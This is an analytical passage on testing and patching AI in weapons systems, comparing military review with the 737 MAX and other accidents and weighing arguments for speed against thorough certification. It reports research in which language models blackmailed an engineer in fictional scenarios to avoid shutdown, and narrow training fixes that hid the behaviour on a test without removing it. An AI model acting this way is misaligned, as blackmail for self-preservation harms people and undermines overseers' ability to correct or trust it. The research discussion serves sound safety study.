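An enemy is trying to make the weapon fail, which changes what a test result means. The limit of 1 percent from 300 trials is an average over the situations the testers chose. Suppose a drone's software works in 99 percent of situations but fails whenever a vehicle carries a certain pattern of netting. Once the enemy discovers this, it can put that netting on every vehicle, and the failure rate could rise from 1 percent in testing to nearly 100 percent in battle without any change to the software.

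A patch can create a new weakness. If engineers stop a drone from attacking ambulances by teaching it to avoid vehicles with a red cross, an unscrupulous enemy can paint red crosses on its trucks. The patch would still be worth having, but a test using only real ambulances would not reveal this weakness.

The Pentagon's rules call for tests against an adaptive enemy. Human teams playing the enemy can find many tricks, especially if they get time and a reward for succeeding, but they can't be sure of finding the one a real opponent will use. Scharre likewise points out that even when a system performs well in testing, its designers don't know what the enemy will do or how the two sides' machines will interact. This problem is smallest for software the enemy seldom encounters, such as a program that schedules aircraft maintenance, although hackers may still attack it.

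### Patching a learned model

MCAS followed written rules, so engineers could work out from them how it would respond to a bad vane reading and where the revised software would stop it. Cummings says most AI in weapons today is also rule-based, so engineers can analyze a patch to it in much the same way. But she also describes major efforts to put neural networks into weapons.

Training shapes a neural network's behavior by adjusting a very large set of numbers. Retraining it to recognize a new tank can change many of those numbers, and no line of code shows which other judgments will change with them. Interpretability researchers try to explain how networks produce their answers. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms fully, but Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that over the past year the team has moved toward work with nearer-term uses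 for safety. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025).

These methods are already useful for investigating why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. The FAA demanded much more of Boeing, which had to trace foreseeable failures before the aircraft flew again. Testers of a retrained network have to rely mainly on observing what it does.

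Experiments at Anthropic show how this can mislead them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct language models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their most direct fix, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations, reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more data to about 1 percent.

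The patch, which used training cases like those in the test, worked on that test but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. The researchers consider such a fix risky because it removes the warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem. A military tester would face the same risk if engineers retrained a target recognizer on the decoys that had fooled it and then tested it on similar decoys.

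The researchers got better results by teaching a model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test. This matched the best direct fix with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model did better in the wider audit. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. But it is hard to know in advance whether a failure is narrow.

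Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) is more encouraging about targeted repairs. Working without human direction, the company's model Claude retrained models to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. It found fixes for all ten that improved the target benchmarks without degrading the models' abilities. This is good evidence that developers can repair known faults quickly and without obvious side effects. Separate audits are still needed, because Kutasov and colleagues' direct fix also did well on its target.

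A repair may not survive later training either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training a model on documents about misbehaving AI tended to disappear once the model learned to reason. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements lasted through later training. Testers therefore need to recheck old repairs after each round of training. If the Pentagon replaces a model with a supplier's newer one, they can't assume that the old model's repairs carry over.

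Engineers can depend less on the network by adding explicit limits in ordinary code. This code can block a drone from attacking outside a set area or after a set time, whatever the network outputs, much as Boeing capped how far the revised MCAS can move the stabilizer. Reviewers can analyze the code for those limits line by line. The limits would not stop the drone from attacking the wrong vehicle inside the area.

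### The case for speed

The best argument against civilian-style review is that soldiers die while they wait for repairs. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for so long that a timing error made its missile tracking less precise. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that specialists had already written a patch but did not prioritize it because they doubted anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it.

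A force that could have diagnosed the error, corrected it and updated every battery within days would have been safer, and in that sense fast patching is a safety capability. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, while the fighting in the Gulf War lasted about six weeks. An army that took as long as the FAA to review a fix to its missile defenses could lose a war before the review ended.

*Machine Failing* extends the argument beyond emergencies. It attributes several military accidents to a development process in which users see the software only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. It argues that shorter cycles with regular feedback would expose more hazards. As a positive example, it cites software from the Air Force's Kessel Run unit, which developers updated repeatedly during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

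The late Dhahran patch is a strong case for being able to patch quickly, but a weaker one for testing less. The patch was late because specialists misjudged how soldiers used the system, and *Machine Failing* does not attribute the delay to a long safety review. The fault also had a known cause in explicit code, so the fix was easier to check than a retrained neural network would be.

Haste has also killed people. Scharre describes how schedule pressure led the V-22 Osprey aircraft program to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused an April 2000 crash that killed 19 service members. A software patch could not have restored the lift the aircraft had lost.

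A hurried wartime review is easiest to justify when the current version is already failing, but preparing before the war can shorten any review. Testers can build test ranges and simulators, agree on pass marks, and keep an older version ready to reload, as Airbus did with the A320.

### What others draw from the comparison

Cummings and Scharre both want much better testing, but they differ on how much human control can contribute. Cummings argues that weapons move too fast for people to supervise them meaningfully, so people must exercise judgment beforehand, when they certify the weapon. She set out this choice between "meaningful human control" and "meaningful human certification" in an earlier article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. She opposes a ban because the same AI has many civilian uses.

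Scharre puts more weight on keeping people in charge during a war, especially over escalation and nuclear weapons. He argues that a human can follow an order to defend a position without starting a war, while a machine might not understand the consequences in the same way. Kahn and colleagues take a middle position, concluding that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident but that well-matched human and technical safeguards offer the best chance of reducing the risk.

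Cummings has the better argument for missile defense, where the decision may take seconds, but Scharre's is stronger when there is time to think. Cummings's case against generative AI in weapons is less secure than her crash data because it relies partly on tests of GPT-4, a model several generations old.

They also use the civilian accidents for different purposes. Cummings wants to know how the technology fails, while Scharre is more interested in why organizations release it too early. He suggests that companies' rush to beat competitors may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and the 737 MAX. Fear of a rival could push armed forces into a similar "race to the bottom" on safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) places more of the blame on AI companies, which it accuses of replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones that make it easier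 for armed forces to adopt their models.

Cummings partly agrees with the advocates of speed about the value of early use. She says real-world driving exposed failures that developers had not foreseen, and she thinks simulation alone would have missed them. Self-driving companies got this experience on the streets of San Francisco, where other road users bore part of the risk. Cummings wants armed forces to get it on physical test ranges instead, which countries could share to spread the cost.
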